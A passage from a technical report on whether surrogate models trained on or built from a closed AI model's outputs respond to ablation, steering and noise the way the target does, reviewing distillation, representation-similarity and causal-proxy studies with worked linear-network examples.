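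Comparing the surrogate's activations with the deployed network's becomes worthless if the evaluator may choose any map between them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complex non-linear map can align any network with any algorithm. They tested this on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". They took language models with random weights, which can't do the task, and fitted a non-linear map between their activations and an algorithm that can. When they swapped activations between runs, the models' answers changed as the algorithm predicted 100% of the time. A flexible enough map between two networks would probably hide their differences in the same way. An evaluator should therefore restrict the map, for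 instance to linear functions, and fix it before looking at the perturbation results.

### Two networks with the same outputs

Take a network with two layers and no non-linear step between them. It computes hidden activations $h = W_1 x$ and an output $y = W_2 h$. Choose any invertible matrix $Q$, replace $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and replace $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$. The new output is

$$y' = (W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\,x = W_2 W_1 x = y$$

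The outputs are identical for every possible input, but the hidden activations are now $Qh$ instead of $h$.

Let network A have $W_1$ equal to the identity matrix and $W_2 = (1, 1)$, so that it adds its two inputs. Build network B from it with

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 Q^{-1} = (1, 1)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = (1, 0)$$

For the input (3, 5), the two networks compute the following:

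| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations | (3, 5) | (8, 5) |
| Output weights | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Output | 8 | 8 |
| Output with unit 1 set to zero | 5 | 0 |
| Output with unit 2 set to zero | 3 | 8 |

An evaluator who ablated B's units would conclude that only unit 1 contributes to the output, even though both units contribute in A.

If $P$ is the matrix that zeroes a unit in A, the matching perturbation of B is $QPQ^{-1}$. For unit 1 in A, this means overwriting B's unit 1 with the value of its unit 2. B's hidden activations become (5, 5) and its output is 5, as in A. So the two networks are interventionally equivalent under the map $Q$, but not if the evaluator pairs unit 1 in A with unit 1 in B. The evaluator can't work out $Q$ from the outputs, because they are the same whatever $Q$ is.

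A change of scale alone can also mislead. Build network C from A with $Q = \mathrm{diag}(10, 0.1)$, which makes unit 1 ten times larger and unit 2 ten times smaller. The output weights become (0.1, 10). Ablating either unit to zero now has the same effect in both networks, since no unit's contribution has moved to another. Noise injection gives very different results. If the evaluator adds independent noise of variance $s$ to each hidden unit, the output variances are

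$$\text{A: } (1^2 + 1^2)\,s = 2s, \qquad \text{C: } (0.1^2 + 10^2)\,s = 100.01s$$

C looks fifty times as fragile as A, although they compute the same function. Scaling the noise to each unit's usual size would give $2s$ in both.

Real networks have non-linear steps, which rule out most choices of $Q$. If the step is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, reordering the neurons and rescaling each one by a positive factor still leave the outputs unchanged. But transformers also contain pairs of matrices with no non-linear step between them. In an attention head, one matrix computes the values and another writes the result to the residual stream, so any invertible $Q$ between them leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

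### Which solutions fix the hidden layer

Training might still favour some of these networks over others. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom remains in a two-layer linear network that has reached the lowest possible squared error on its training data. They divide the solutions according to what else they minimise, where the size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries:

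| What the solution minimises besides training error | Hidden activations on the training data |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Size of the product $W_2W_1$ | Almost arbitrary |
| Size of the hidden activations plus size of $W_2$ | Fixed, up to a rotation or reflection |
| Size of $W_1$ plus size of $W_2$ | Fixed, up to a rotation or reflection |

A network's hidden activations can take almost any shape while it still does its task perfectly. Braun and colleagues, for example, found a solution whose hidden activations, plotted as points, form an elephant.

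They then asked what could push a network towards the solutions with fixed activations. Doing well on new data doesn't, since the theorems allow almost arbitrary activations there too. A surrogate that matches its target on held-out prompts may therefore have quite different activations. Robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't help either, whereas robustness to noise in the weights does. With input noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected error is

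$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\lVert W_2W_1 \rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

The noise passes through both matrices, so only their product matters, and $Q$ cancels out of the product. With suitably scaled noise in the weights and $P$ training examples $X$, the expected error is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\Big(\lVert W_1X \rVert^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert^2 + \text{constant}\Big)$$

The hidden activations multiply any noise in $W_2$, and $W_2$ multiplies any noise in $W_1$. $Q$ therefore changes each term separately and no longer cancels. For the single input (3, 5), the two squared terms add up to 36 in network A and about 1,000 in network C, so the same weight noise changes C's output much more.

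Suppose the only training example is the input (3, 5) with output 8. The output weights $w$ and hidden activations $h$ must satisfy $w \cdot h = 8$, so $\lVert h \rVert^2 + \lVert w \rVert^2$ is at least 16. It reaches 16 only when $w = h$ and both have length $\sqrt{8}$, but they can still be rotated together to point in any direction. For example, $h = w = (2, 2)$ and $h = w = (\sqrt{8}, 0)$ both reach the minimum. Zeroing unit 1 changes the output to 4 in the first network and 0 in the second, while adding independent noise of variance $s$ to each unit gives an output variance of $8s$ in both. So even when two networks with equal outputs both tolerate weight noise as well as possible, they can respond differently to ablating a single unit, although they respond equally to the noise test.

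Developers often penalise large weights during training, which favours the solutions in the last row of the table. 8-bit quantisation resembles adding a small amount of noise to the weights, and language models tolerate it fairly well. Both facts suggest that real models' representations are less arbitrary than the general case allows. But the theorems concern exact minima in linear networks, and Braun and colleagues caution against assuming that similar functions imply similar representations without a specific reason.

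They found a similar freedom in a non-linear network, a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons trained to recognise handwritten digits. They altered it until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, yet its predicted labels didn't change for any image in the training set. They also applied changes that preserve the outputs exactly, such as duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. If the original neuron added 6 to a logit, each copy adds 3, so ablating one copy makes the neuron seem half as important.

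### Two drawings of a skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that learned the same function in different ways. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returns a colour, so running it on every pixel draws a picture. That picture shows the network's complete behaviour on the pixel grid, whereas no test could show a language model's complete behaviour.

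One of the networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 variants at a time, with no fixed goal. Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same layers, started it from random weights and trained it by ordinary gradient descent to reproduce the first network's output at each pixel. The second network is in effect a surrogate trained on all the inputs, and its skull looks identical to the first.

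The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, some weights control recognisable features. For example, one changes how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. Most changes keep the face symmetrical. In the trained network, every weight they varied distorted the picture in ways that meant nothing to a viewer, and almost always broke the symmetry. An evaluator who tested the trained network as a surrogate would wrongly conclude that no single weight in the Picbreeder network controls the mouth.

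Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a "fractured entangled representation", fractured because it computes the two halves of the face separately and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. One objection is that the network may have the same orderly features spread across many neurons, where changing single weights can't isolate them, which would be another case of an unknown $Q$. They reply that its neurons show fine-grained patterns that look nothing like a skull, and that moving many weights at once in random directions also breaks up its picture but changes the Picbreeder skull in meaningful ways.

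The comparison relies on judging pictures by eye, and the researchers chose which sweeps to show in the paper, though they published the full set. The networks are tiny, and the paper covers only a few images. More importantly, one network came from evolution guided by people and the other from gradient descent. An evaluator's surrogate and target would both come from gradient descent, so they might resemble each other more than these two do. The skull example proves that two networks can produce identical outputs and still differ greatly inside, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

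### Models that predict well but get the mechanism wrong

Neuroscientists faced this problem before AI evaluators did. They score artificial networks by how well the networks' activations predict recordings from an animal's brain, and some have taken a high score as evidence that the brain works the same way. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested this inference by replacing the brain with an artificial network of known design. The study used six image-recognition networks in turn as the target, and the candidates had the same six designs but were in nearly every case trained separately from the target. If the scores were reliable, the candidate with the target's design would always score highest.

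Linear regression, which predicts each of the target's neurons from a candidate's activations, scored the correct design highest for most layers, but a wrong design scored higher for several layers of three of the targets. One of these errors would have led a neuroscientist to infer that the target had feedback connections when it had none. A second score, centred kernel alignment, compares which images two networks treat as similar. It ranked the correct design highest for the targets tested, but some wrong designs scored nearly as high. When the target's exact design was left out of the candidates to test only whether the target used convolution or attention, the scores of the convolutional and attention-based candidates overlapped for many layers.

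Han and colleagues made the task easier than it is with a brain, since there was no measurement noise and the right answer was among the candidates. An evaluator with only a closed model's outputs couldn't compute either score. Both scores also use activations that the researchers only record, so even a high score doesn't establish how the two networks respond to perturbation.

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, did test the response. They simulated part of a young zebrafish's visual system, with 36 neural units whose connections they knew exactly, and had a language model write and refine programs to predict the units' activity. The programs saw the activity under three patterns of visual motion, and the researchers held back a fourth pattern. In a second search, they also told the language model which connections exist, but not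 how strong they are. The best program from each search had the following errors:

| Error | Without the wiring | With the wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity, familiar patterns | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Predicting activity, held-back pattern | 0.140 | 0.00027 |
| How strongly units affect one another | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Response to a jolt, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Response to a jolt, while swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 |

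Both programs reproduced the familiar patterns almost perfectly, on a scale where activity runs from 0 to 1. To perturb them, the researchers set every unit to its maximum and let the system run for 32 steps. The program that lacked the wiring oscillated, which the real circuit doesn't do. It made little use of the inputs that drive one group of units and relied instead on connections among those units that the real circuit doesn't have.

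This failure is more worrying for a trained surrogate than the skull example is. The program learned from the activity of all 36 units, whereas a surrogate learns only from outputs. Each unit in the program also had a known counterpart in the fish, so the second premise held without anyone having to guess the map, but the third premise still failed.

The pattern the researchers held back exposed the fault, and testing a surrogate on unfamiliar prompts may expose similar ones. But such testing can't expose a difference like the one between networks A and B, which produce the same output for every input. Knowing the wiring helped because the fish's connections are sparse. In a transformer, every neuron in an MLP can receive input from the whole residual stream, so knowing the target's architecture would probably constrain a surrogate much less.

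Causal inference has a well-known version of this problem. *CIDER-FM* (Gao, Reuter and colleagues, 2026) explains that several causal models can fit the same observations and still predict different results for an experiment. It also shows that data from experiments on other variables can rule out some of these models. By the same reasoning, if a company ran even a few perturbations on the target for an evaluator, the results could rule out surrogates whose outputs match the target's.

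### Whether separately trained networks converge

These failures might be uncommon in practice. Large networks that learn from similar text may arrive at similar internal solutions, in which case a good imitation would resemble its target internally too. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) quotes Roeder and colleagues' claim that, as models and datasets grow, learned representations tend to become equal up to a linear transformation.

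The paper proves, for a certain class of models, that a small KL divergence between two models' outputs doesn't guarantee similar representations. Two models can both come arbitrarily close to the best possible fit and still have entirely dissimilar representations. This result applies directly to surrogates, because KL divergence is a common measure of how well a surrogate matches its target. But the paper also defines a different distance between outputs, and proves that when this distance is small, the representations are similar up to an invertible linear map. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer by that distance and had more similar representations, which gives some support to the idea that scale helps.

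Some of the best evidence for convergence in language models comes from Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They wanted to tell whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. Their method has three steps:

1. Make variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the task.
2. Measure how well a linear map can translate one network's activations into another's.
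3. Check whether a model's variants are closer to it than to the other model. The score, called congruity, is 1 if they are equally close to both and 0 if they are always closer to their own.

The researchers first tried the method on 600 small transformers, into which they had built six algorithms. All the transformers solved the same puzzle with at least 96% accuracy. Four of the algorithms sort a list of numbers and two count them. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The activations therefore helped identify the algorithm, which the transformers' similar behaviour did not reveal.

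Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the sentences about John and Mary. Average congruity was 0.73 among the GPT-2 models, 0.92 among the Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier work that found one mechanism in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva suggest that for this task, a researcher could study the 160-million-parameter Pythia model instead of the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

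That is encouraging for a surrogate from the target's own family. But an evaluator who imitates a closed model usually has to start from another developer's open model, so the low score of 0.13 is more relevant. Training on the target's answers might raise that score, but Sun and Toneva didn't test that. They also studied only one narrow task, and their score compares activations, not responses to matching perturbations.

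Suppose the optimists are right, and the surrogate's activations at some layer equal the target's multiplied by an unknown matrix $Q$. Suppose also that the later layers undo $Q$, as in networks A and B. Whether a result carries over then depends on the perturbation and on $Q$:

| Perturbation | $Q$ rescales each unit | $Q$ is a rotation | $Q$ is any invertible matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with a vector computed afresh from the same texts | Same effect | Same effect | Same effect |
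| Patching in the whole layer from another run | Same effect | Same effect | Same effect |
| Setting one unit to zero | Same effect | Different | Different |
| Adding equal noise to every unit | Different | Same effect | Different |

Steering works in the surrogate because the evaluator does not need to know $Q$, the linear map from the target's activations to the surrogate's. If pairs of texts give the vector $v$ in the target, the same pairs give $Qv$ in the surrogate, and the surrogate's later layers respond to $Qv$ as the target's respond to $v$. This holds only if the evaluator keeps the vector at its original length, because $Q$ can change that length. Similarity up to a linear map is therefore enough for some perturbation tests but not for ablating single neurons.

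Comparing activations can't confirm the strong assumption about later layers. Suppose two versions of network A each have a third hidden unit that is zero for every input, with an output weight of 0 in one version and 10 in the other. Their activations and outputs are identical on all inputs, so any similarity score would be perfect. But equal noise on all three units gives an output variance of $2s$ when the weight is 0 and $102s$ when it is 10. The theorems of Braun and colleagues allow this difference because training data doesn't constrain the weights a network applies to hidden directions that the data never activates.

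A steering vector built from recorded activations stays within the directions that the data uses, which is another reason to trust it more than random noise. But in a deep network, strong steering can push activations into combinations that never occur in ordinary use, where two similar networks may respond differently. Some methods try to reduce this difference by training the surrogate to respond to perturbations as the target does, but they require access to the target's internals.

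### Why a same-weights copy escapes the problem

A same-weights copy has the target's $W_1$ and $W_2$ separately, whereas matching outputs only ensures that their product matches. $Q$ is the identity matrix and the weights file labels every part, so no map has to be found. The copy also has the target's weights for hidden directions that no prompt activates. It therefore responds as the target does even to perturbations unlike anything in ordinary use, apart from differences in rounding, settings and software.

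Folding normalisation weights introduces a $Q$, a rescaling like the one that turns network A into network C, but the evaluator knows this $Q$ exactly. With a trained surrogate, the evaluator would have to estimate $Q$ by comparing the surrogate's activations with the target's, which requires access to the target's internals.

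## Surrogates trained on the target's outputs

An evaluator who can't get a closed model's weights can train a surrogate on the model's answers and instrument that instead. As the example of networks A and B showed, matching the target's outputs doesn't guarantee that the surrogate responds to perturbations as the target does. In practice, trained surrogates often don't match the outputs very closely either, so the inference can fail at its first premise. A few researchers have tried to do better by also training the surrogate on how the target's output changes under edits or interventions.

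### How distillation works

The literature on distillation calls the target the teacher and the surrogate the student. The procedure is as follows:

1. The evaluator collects prompts like the ones the test will use.
2. They send each prompt to the teacher and save the answer, along with the token probabilities if the interface returns them.
3. They choose a student, which can be a network with random weights or an existing open model.
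4. The student reads a prompt and the teacher's answer up to some position, and computes its own probabilities for the next token.
5. A loss function scores how far those probabilities are from the teacher's, and the training program adjusts the student's weights to lower the score.
6. After many repetitions of steps 4 and 5, the evaluator measures agreement on prompts held back from training.

If the teacher's logits at one position are $z_t$ and the student's are $z_s$, the usual loss is

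$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}} = -\tau^2 \sum_v p_\tau(v) \ln q_\tau(v), \qquad p_\tau = \mathrm{softmax}(z_t/\tau), \quad q_\tau = \mathrm{softmax}(z_s/\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. At $\tau = 1$, the loss equals the KL divergence from teacher to student plus a term that the student can't change, so lowering one lowers the other. Developers often add a second loss that rewards the correct answer, whatever the teacher said. An evaluator building a surrogate should leave that out, because the surrogate should copy the teacher's mistakes too.

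A temperature above 1 gives unlikely tokens more weight. In the earlier example of a harmful request, the target opened with "Sorry" 90% of the time, "I" 9% and "Sure" 1%. At $\tau = 2$ these become 70%, 22% and 7%, so matching the target on "Sure" matters more in the student's training. Very high temperatures can make the student worse. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested three temperatures on language models. A temperature of 2 worked best, while at 5 one small student's score on mathematics problems fell to 8.3%.

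Some interfaces return only text. The evaluator then trains the student to give a high probability to each answer $y$ that the teacher wrote:

$$-\ln q(y \mid x) = -\sum_i \ln q(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Averaged over enough sampled answers, this loss has the same minimum as the previous one at $\tau = 1$, but the student needs many more queries to learn about rare tokens. If "Sure" has a 1% chance of opening an answer, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 sampled answers opens with it, whereas one query that returned the probabilities would show the 1%. If the service's sampling rules exclude "Sure", as a threshold of 0.99 does in this example, sampled answers will never reveal that probability.

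The student in this procedure learns only from text the teacher generated. When it is used, it continues its own text, which may soon contain a mistake the teacher never makes. Ramesh and colleagues describe a method that reduces this mismatch. The student generates some of the training answers, and the loss measures the difference between the two models' probabilities on them. But this method requires an interface that returns the teacher's probabilities for text the evaluator supplies.

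### Students that don't match their teachers

Distillation can produce a near-perfect imitation in easy cases. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues distilled a small network that reads handwritten digits into another of the same design. With enough training images, the two networks gave the same answer on over 99% of test images.

Larger networks did much worse. The researchers next used ResNet-56, a 56-layer image-recognition network, and CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. The student again had the teacher's design, so a student with the teacher's weights would have agreed with it on every image. Training didn't find those weights or any others that worked as well. The table gives top-1 agreement in several of the experiments:

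| Teacher and student | Images used to measure agreement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Digit reader, same design | Test | Over 99% |
| ResNet-56, same design | Test | Below 80% |
| Five ResNet-56 networks averaged, one ResNet-56 student | Test | 86% at best |
| ResNet-56, same design, 50,000 synthetic images added | Training | 95% |
| ResNet-56, same design, heavily altered images | Training | 60% |
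| ResNet-20, same design | Training | 83.3% at best |

Even 86% agreement may overstate how much the student learned from its teacher, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. If one model is right on 95% of images and another on 75%, they agree on at least 70%, even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. Stanton and colleagues therefore distilled other students from a separately trained teacher and compared them with the first teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did. An evaluator who reports 86% agreement between a surrogate and its target should also report how often the target agrees with an unrelated model of similar accuracy.

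The researchers found similar shortfalls with another network design, a larger image collection and a film-review classification task. Using more training images raised test agreement only modestly. The shortfalls arose mainly because training failed to make the student match the teacher even on the training data. With the smaller ResNet-20, agreement on that data rose from 79% after 300 passes to only 83.3% after 5,000.

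They then started the student partway between random weights $\theta_r$ and the teacher's final weights $\theta_t$:

$$\theta_s = \lambda\,\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_r$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or less, the trained student still often disagreed with the teacher. At 0.375, agreement on the training data jumped to nearly 100%. Giving the student the teacher's initial random weights didn't help. Test agreement was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% for a student given new random weights. In this experiment, a near-perfect match required a large share of the teacher's final weights, and an evaluator who has those can make a same-weights copy instead.

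### What language-model students copy

Ramesh and colleagues distilled Qwen and Llama models into students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured agreement as the share of problems on which a student and its teacher gave the same final answer. For small students of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, agreement reached 89.1% and 94.5% on two sets of simple arithmetic problems. Each problem has one right answer, so these figures again partly reflect that both models can do arithmetic.

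The same study compared the models' written reasoning using BLEU, a score for overlap in wording. Distillation produced more overlap than ordinary fine-tuning. But on six sets of mathematics problems, overlap did not correlate significantly with the students' performance. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that a student may learn to solve a task without learning the teacher's way of reasoning. The correlations don't prove this, since they would also be weak if all the students followed their teachers about equally closely. High overlap also wouldn't prove that the models' internals match.

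On one of the arithmetic sets, students that agreed more with their teachers performed worse, with a rank correlation of −0.63. The paper sometimes uses "performance" to mean the gain from distillation, which may explain the negative correlation, because a student that already agrees with its teacher has little to gain.

The amount of training data also affects how much a student gains from the teacher's outputs. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein et al., 2025) compares distillation with training on the correct labels, using different fractions of the teacher's data. With about a tenth of the CIFAR-100 images, students reached 35.4% accuracy when trained on labels and 60.8% when trained on the teacher's probabilities. With all the images, they reached 74.4% and 76.5%. Much of the benefit disappeared when students saw only the teacher's top choice, which suggests that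 an evaluator with a text-only interface will need more data.

Students that gained more accuracy from distillation also tended to agree more with their teachers. Stanton and colleagues had found cases where closer agreement came with lower accuracy, but they hadn't looked at such small datasets. In both studies, agreement on the harder tasks was below 100%.

More data may not make the student match the teacher completely. In one experiment, Lanzillotta and colleagues trained students on up to 20 times as many images as the teacher had seen. As the data increased, the student's agreement with the teacher on training images and on test images approached the same value, but that value was below 100% even when the student was larger than the teacher. The difference between training and test agreement shrank roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so halving the difference would take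 four times the data. The researchers advise caution about this experiment because they hadn't tuned its training settings.

They also compared the networks' last hidden layers. Centred kernel alignment measures how closely two networks agree on which inputs are similar, and rotating a layer does not change the score. By this measure, distilled image students were closer to the teacher than students trained on labels, especially when data was scarce. A neuron-by-neuron comparison showed no such benefit. For one image network, average similarity was 0.40 to 0.49 with distillation and 0.51 to 0.52 without it. An image student may therefore reproduce its teacher's layer up to something like a rotation. If its later layers also undo the rotation, the effects of steering could carry over from student to teacher, but the effects of ablating a single neuron would not.

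The results for language were less encouraging. A GPT-style student with 67 million parameters learned from a 336-million-parameter teacher on the text of books. An identical student trained on the books alone often had a last hidden layer more similar to the teacher's. The experiment covered only one pair of very small models and did not perturb them, but it is a reason to doubt that imitating a language model's outputs also reproduces its internals.

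### Explaining an expensive model with a cheap one

A surrogate that wasn't trained on the target's outputs can also be useful if the evaluator checks where it can be trusted. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used unmodified small open models to explain the answers of expensive models such as GPT-4o.

The explanations come from two standard methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the answer. LIME makes many altered versions of the input, for instance by deleting words at random, and records the model's answer to each. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the answer from which words are present, and the formula's weights serve as the explanation. With 1,000 altered versions per input, explaining GPT-4o's answers to 50 inputs takes 50,000 queries and costs over $100.

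Liu and colleagues measure an explanation's fidelity by how accurately its formula predicts the target's answers to the altered inputs. They decide whether to use a cheap model's explanations in two steps:

1. Once for each task, they draw inputs on which the two models give the same answer and compute explanations from both. For each input $x_i$ they calculate

$$d_i = q_{\text{proxy}}(x_i) - 0.9\,q_{\text{target}}(x_i)$$

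where $q$ is the fidelity of each model's explanation. After each new input, they compute a 95% confidence interval for the average of $d_i$. They accept the proxy if the whole interval is above zero and reject it if the whole interval is below. If the interval still includes zero after 50 inputs, they don't use the proxy.

2. For each later input, they check that both models give the same answer. If not, they pay for an explanation from the target.

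On sentences from film reviews, GPT-4o's own LIME explanations predicted its answers to altered inputs with 91.7% accuracy, and explanations from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted the same answers with 89.6% accuracy. On MMLU exam questions, the figures were 88.0% and 80.8%. The Qwen result was just above the threshold of 79.2%, which is 90% of the accuracy achieved with GPT-4o's own explanations.

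Proxies reduced the average cost of explaining GPT-4o by 90.5%. On MMLU, the best proxy saved about 79%. Even a free proxy would have left 18% of the original MMLU cost, for screening and for questions on which the models disagreed.

Of the proxies that passed the task-level check, 98.9% were good enough, although the check also rejected some good ones. The check tests an ordinary confidence interval after every new input, which raises the chance of an accidental pass above the stated level, but this seems to have done little harm here. The researchers also planted misleading examples in GPT-4o's prompts. Removing the ones that the proxy's explanations identified restored GPT-4o's accuracy on film reviews to 94.0%, compared with 94.2% using GPT-4o's own explanations and 87.1% with random deletion.

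All of these perturbations change the input, so they don't show that two networks match internally. Networks A and B would pass both checks and receive identical explanations, even though they respond differently to ablation.

### Training a proxy on edited inputs

Surrogates can also be trained on edited inputs. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built proxies in which swapping part of a hidden layer predicts how the target would respond to an edited text. Their targets were four classifiers that assign restaurant reviews one to five stars. The reviews came from CEBaB, a benchmark of 15,089 texts for which people rewrote 2,299 real reviews to change one aspect at a time (food, service, noise or ambience).

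Suppose review $x$ praises the food but complains about the noise, and its edited version $\tilde{x}$ complains about both. One round of training works as follows:

1. Run the target on $x$ and on $\tilde{x}$, and record its two ratings.
2. Run the proxy on $x$ and compare its rating with the target's rating of $x$.
3. Run the proxy on an unrelated review $s$ that also criticises the food. Save the part of one hidden layer that the researchers have reserved for food.
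4. Run the proxy on $x$ again, but overwrite its food part with the saved one. Compare the resulting rating with the target's rating of $\tilde{x}$.
5. Adjust the proxy's weights to reduce both differences.

If $T$ is the target, $S$ the proxy and $H$ the reserved part, the loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(T(x),\,S(x)\big) + 3\,\mathrm{CE}\big(T(\tilde{x}),\,S_{H \leftarrow H(s)}(x)\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}$$

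CE is cross-entropy, the same comparison as in distillation. The last term trains a small classifier to predict the review's opinion of the food from $H$. In step 4, the swapped part is the proxy's only evidence that the food was bad, so training pushes the proxy to store information about food there. In BERT, a 12-layer language model, each aspect had 192 numbers in layer 10.

The training runs the target only on two ordinary texts and never changes its activations. It therefore matches an internal change in the proxy to an edit of the target's input. Interventional equivalence would require matching the proxy's change to an internal change in the target.

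To score a proxy, the benchmark compares the predicted change in the target's output scores with the change that the human edit actually caused. In the table, zero would be a perfect prediction, and the first column of scores shows the error from guessing with a random training review:

| Target | Random review | Best earlier method | Proxy with swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
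| GPT-2 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| LSTM (an older, recurrent design) | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.54 |

The proxies clearly predict the effect of edits better than earlier methods, but a proxy can do this without any special internal structure. Wu and colleagues built a second version with no reserved parts, which learned about the change from an extra token added to the review. Its error on BERT was also 0.45. Another method was to have GPT-3 write the edited review and give it to the target. This had an error of 0.43 for GPT-2 and 0.49 for the LSTM, where it beat the swap.

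The swap also predicted the proxy's response to edits more accurately than the target's. The error was 0.36 for the proxy and 0.41 for the target with GPT-2, and 0.42 and 0.54 with the LSTM.

Another example suggests that training created the reserved parts. Each proxy started with its target's weights. The researchers took a review that called the music too loud and measured how each word affected the rating through the part reserved for noise. In the trained proxy, "loud" had the strongest negative effect, but the same part of the original classifier showed no such pattern. If this one review is typical, an evaluator who ablated the proxy's noise part would be testing a component that the target doesn't have in the same place.

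An outside evaluator also couldn't repeat the experiment as it stands, since they wouldn't have the target's weights to start from. The loss requires only the target's outputs, so the evaluator could start from an open model instead, but Wu and colleagues didn't try this.

### Training on interventions in the target

Researchers who simulate epidemics or economies also use surrogates, because their simulators are slow. Unlike an outside evaluator, they can intervene in the target itself. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) trains surrogates on data from such interventions.

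Their simulator places people on a grid, each of whom is susceptible, infected or recovered. At each step, a susceptible person with $k$ infected neighbours falls ill with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^k$. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and two infected neighbours, that is 36%. Two more parameters set how fast people recover and lose their immunity. A lockdown sets $\alpha$ to zero for five steps. The surrogates predict only how many people are in each group. Training has four steps:

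1. Draw an intervention $\iota$ at random from a chosen distribution $\eta$. It sets the parameters and the initial share of infected people, and may include a lockdown starting at a random time.
2. Run the simulator under that intervention and count the people in each group at every step.
3. Translate the intervention into the surrogate's terms with a map $\omega_\phi$, which contains a small neural network that learns how to convert the parameters.
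4. Adjust the map and the surrogate's weights $\psi$ so that the surrogate gives the observed counts a higher probability.

This minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\iota \sim \eta}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\iota \,\|\, Q^{\psi}_{\omega_\phi(\iota)}\big)\Big]$$

where $P_\iota$ is the simulator's distribution of counts under the intervention and $Q$ is the surrogate's. It has the same form as the average disagreement $R$ used earlier to define interventional equivalence, with KL divergence as the distance.

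For comparison, the researchers trained the same surrogates without any lockdowns. They call these "observationally" trained, but acknowledge that the name is inaccurate because that training also set the simulator's parameters. The comparison therefore shows the value of including the intervention of interest, rather than the value of having any interventions at all. The table gives the median squared error over five repeats, in the paper's units:

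| Surrogate | Training | Error on tests that include lockdowns | Error on tests without lockdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic equations | With lockdowns | 8.2 | 18.4 |
| Epidemic equations | Without | 22.4 | 4.4 |
| Equations plus neural network | With lockdowns | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Equations plus neural network | Without | 18.5 | 2.5 |
| Neural network | With lockdowns | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Neural network | Without | 49.4 | 2.9 |

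For all three designs, surrogates trained without lockdowns had lower error than those trained with them when tested only on ordinary epidemics, but higher error when the tests included lockdowns. Testing only on ordinary epidemics would therefore have led to the wrong choice for every design. In one simulated epidemic, a surrogate trained without lockdowns predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections, but in the simulator the lockdown reduced them.

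The test lockdowns had the same length and range of starting times as those in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the surrogates could predict a different intervention, such as vaccination. A surrogate with a low average error can also have a large error for one intervention. Dyer and colleagues prove a limit on how often this happens. For a randomly drawn intervention, the probability that the divergence is at least $\varepsilon$ is no more than the average cross-entropy divided by $\varepsilon$. But cross-entropy includes the simulator's own randomness, which no surrogate can remove, so the limit may be too loose to be useful even for a very good surrogate.

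These two papers do not show that either this method or the causal proxy works on a current language model. Their largest targets were 12-layer classifiers and a simulated epidemic. To train a surrogate for a language model using Dyer and colleagues' method, an evaluator would need the company to supply records of the model's outputs under ablation or steering. The lockdown results suggest that a surrogate trained on records of steering might still mispredict the effects of ablation.

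## Surrogates that replace parts of the target

A surrogate trained only on outputs can reach the right answers through different internal computations from the target's. A replacement model has less room to differ, because it keeps the target's token embeddings, attention modules and normalisation steps and replaces only the MLPs. Researchers replace the MLPs because they are hard to interpret. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, probably because the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

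### Transcoders

A transcoder is a wide network with one hidden layer that takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write it as

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

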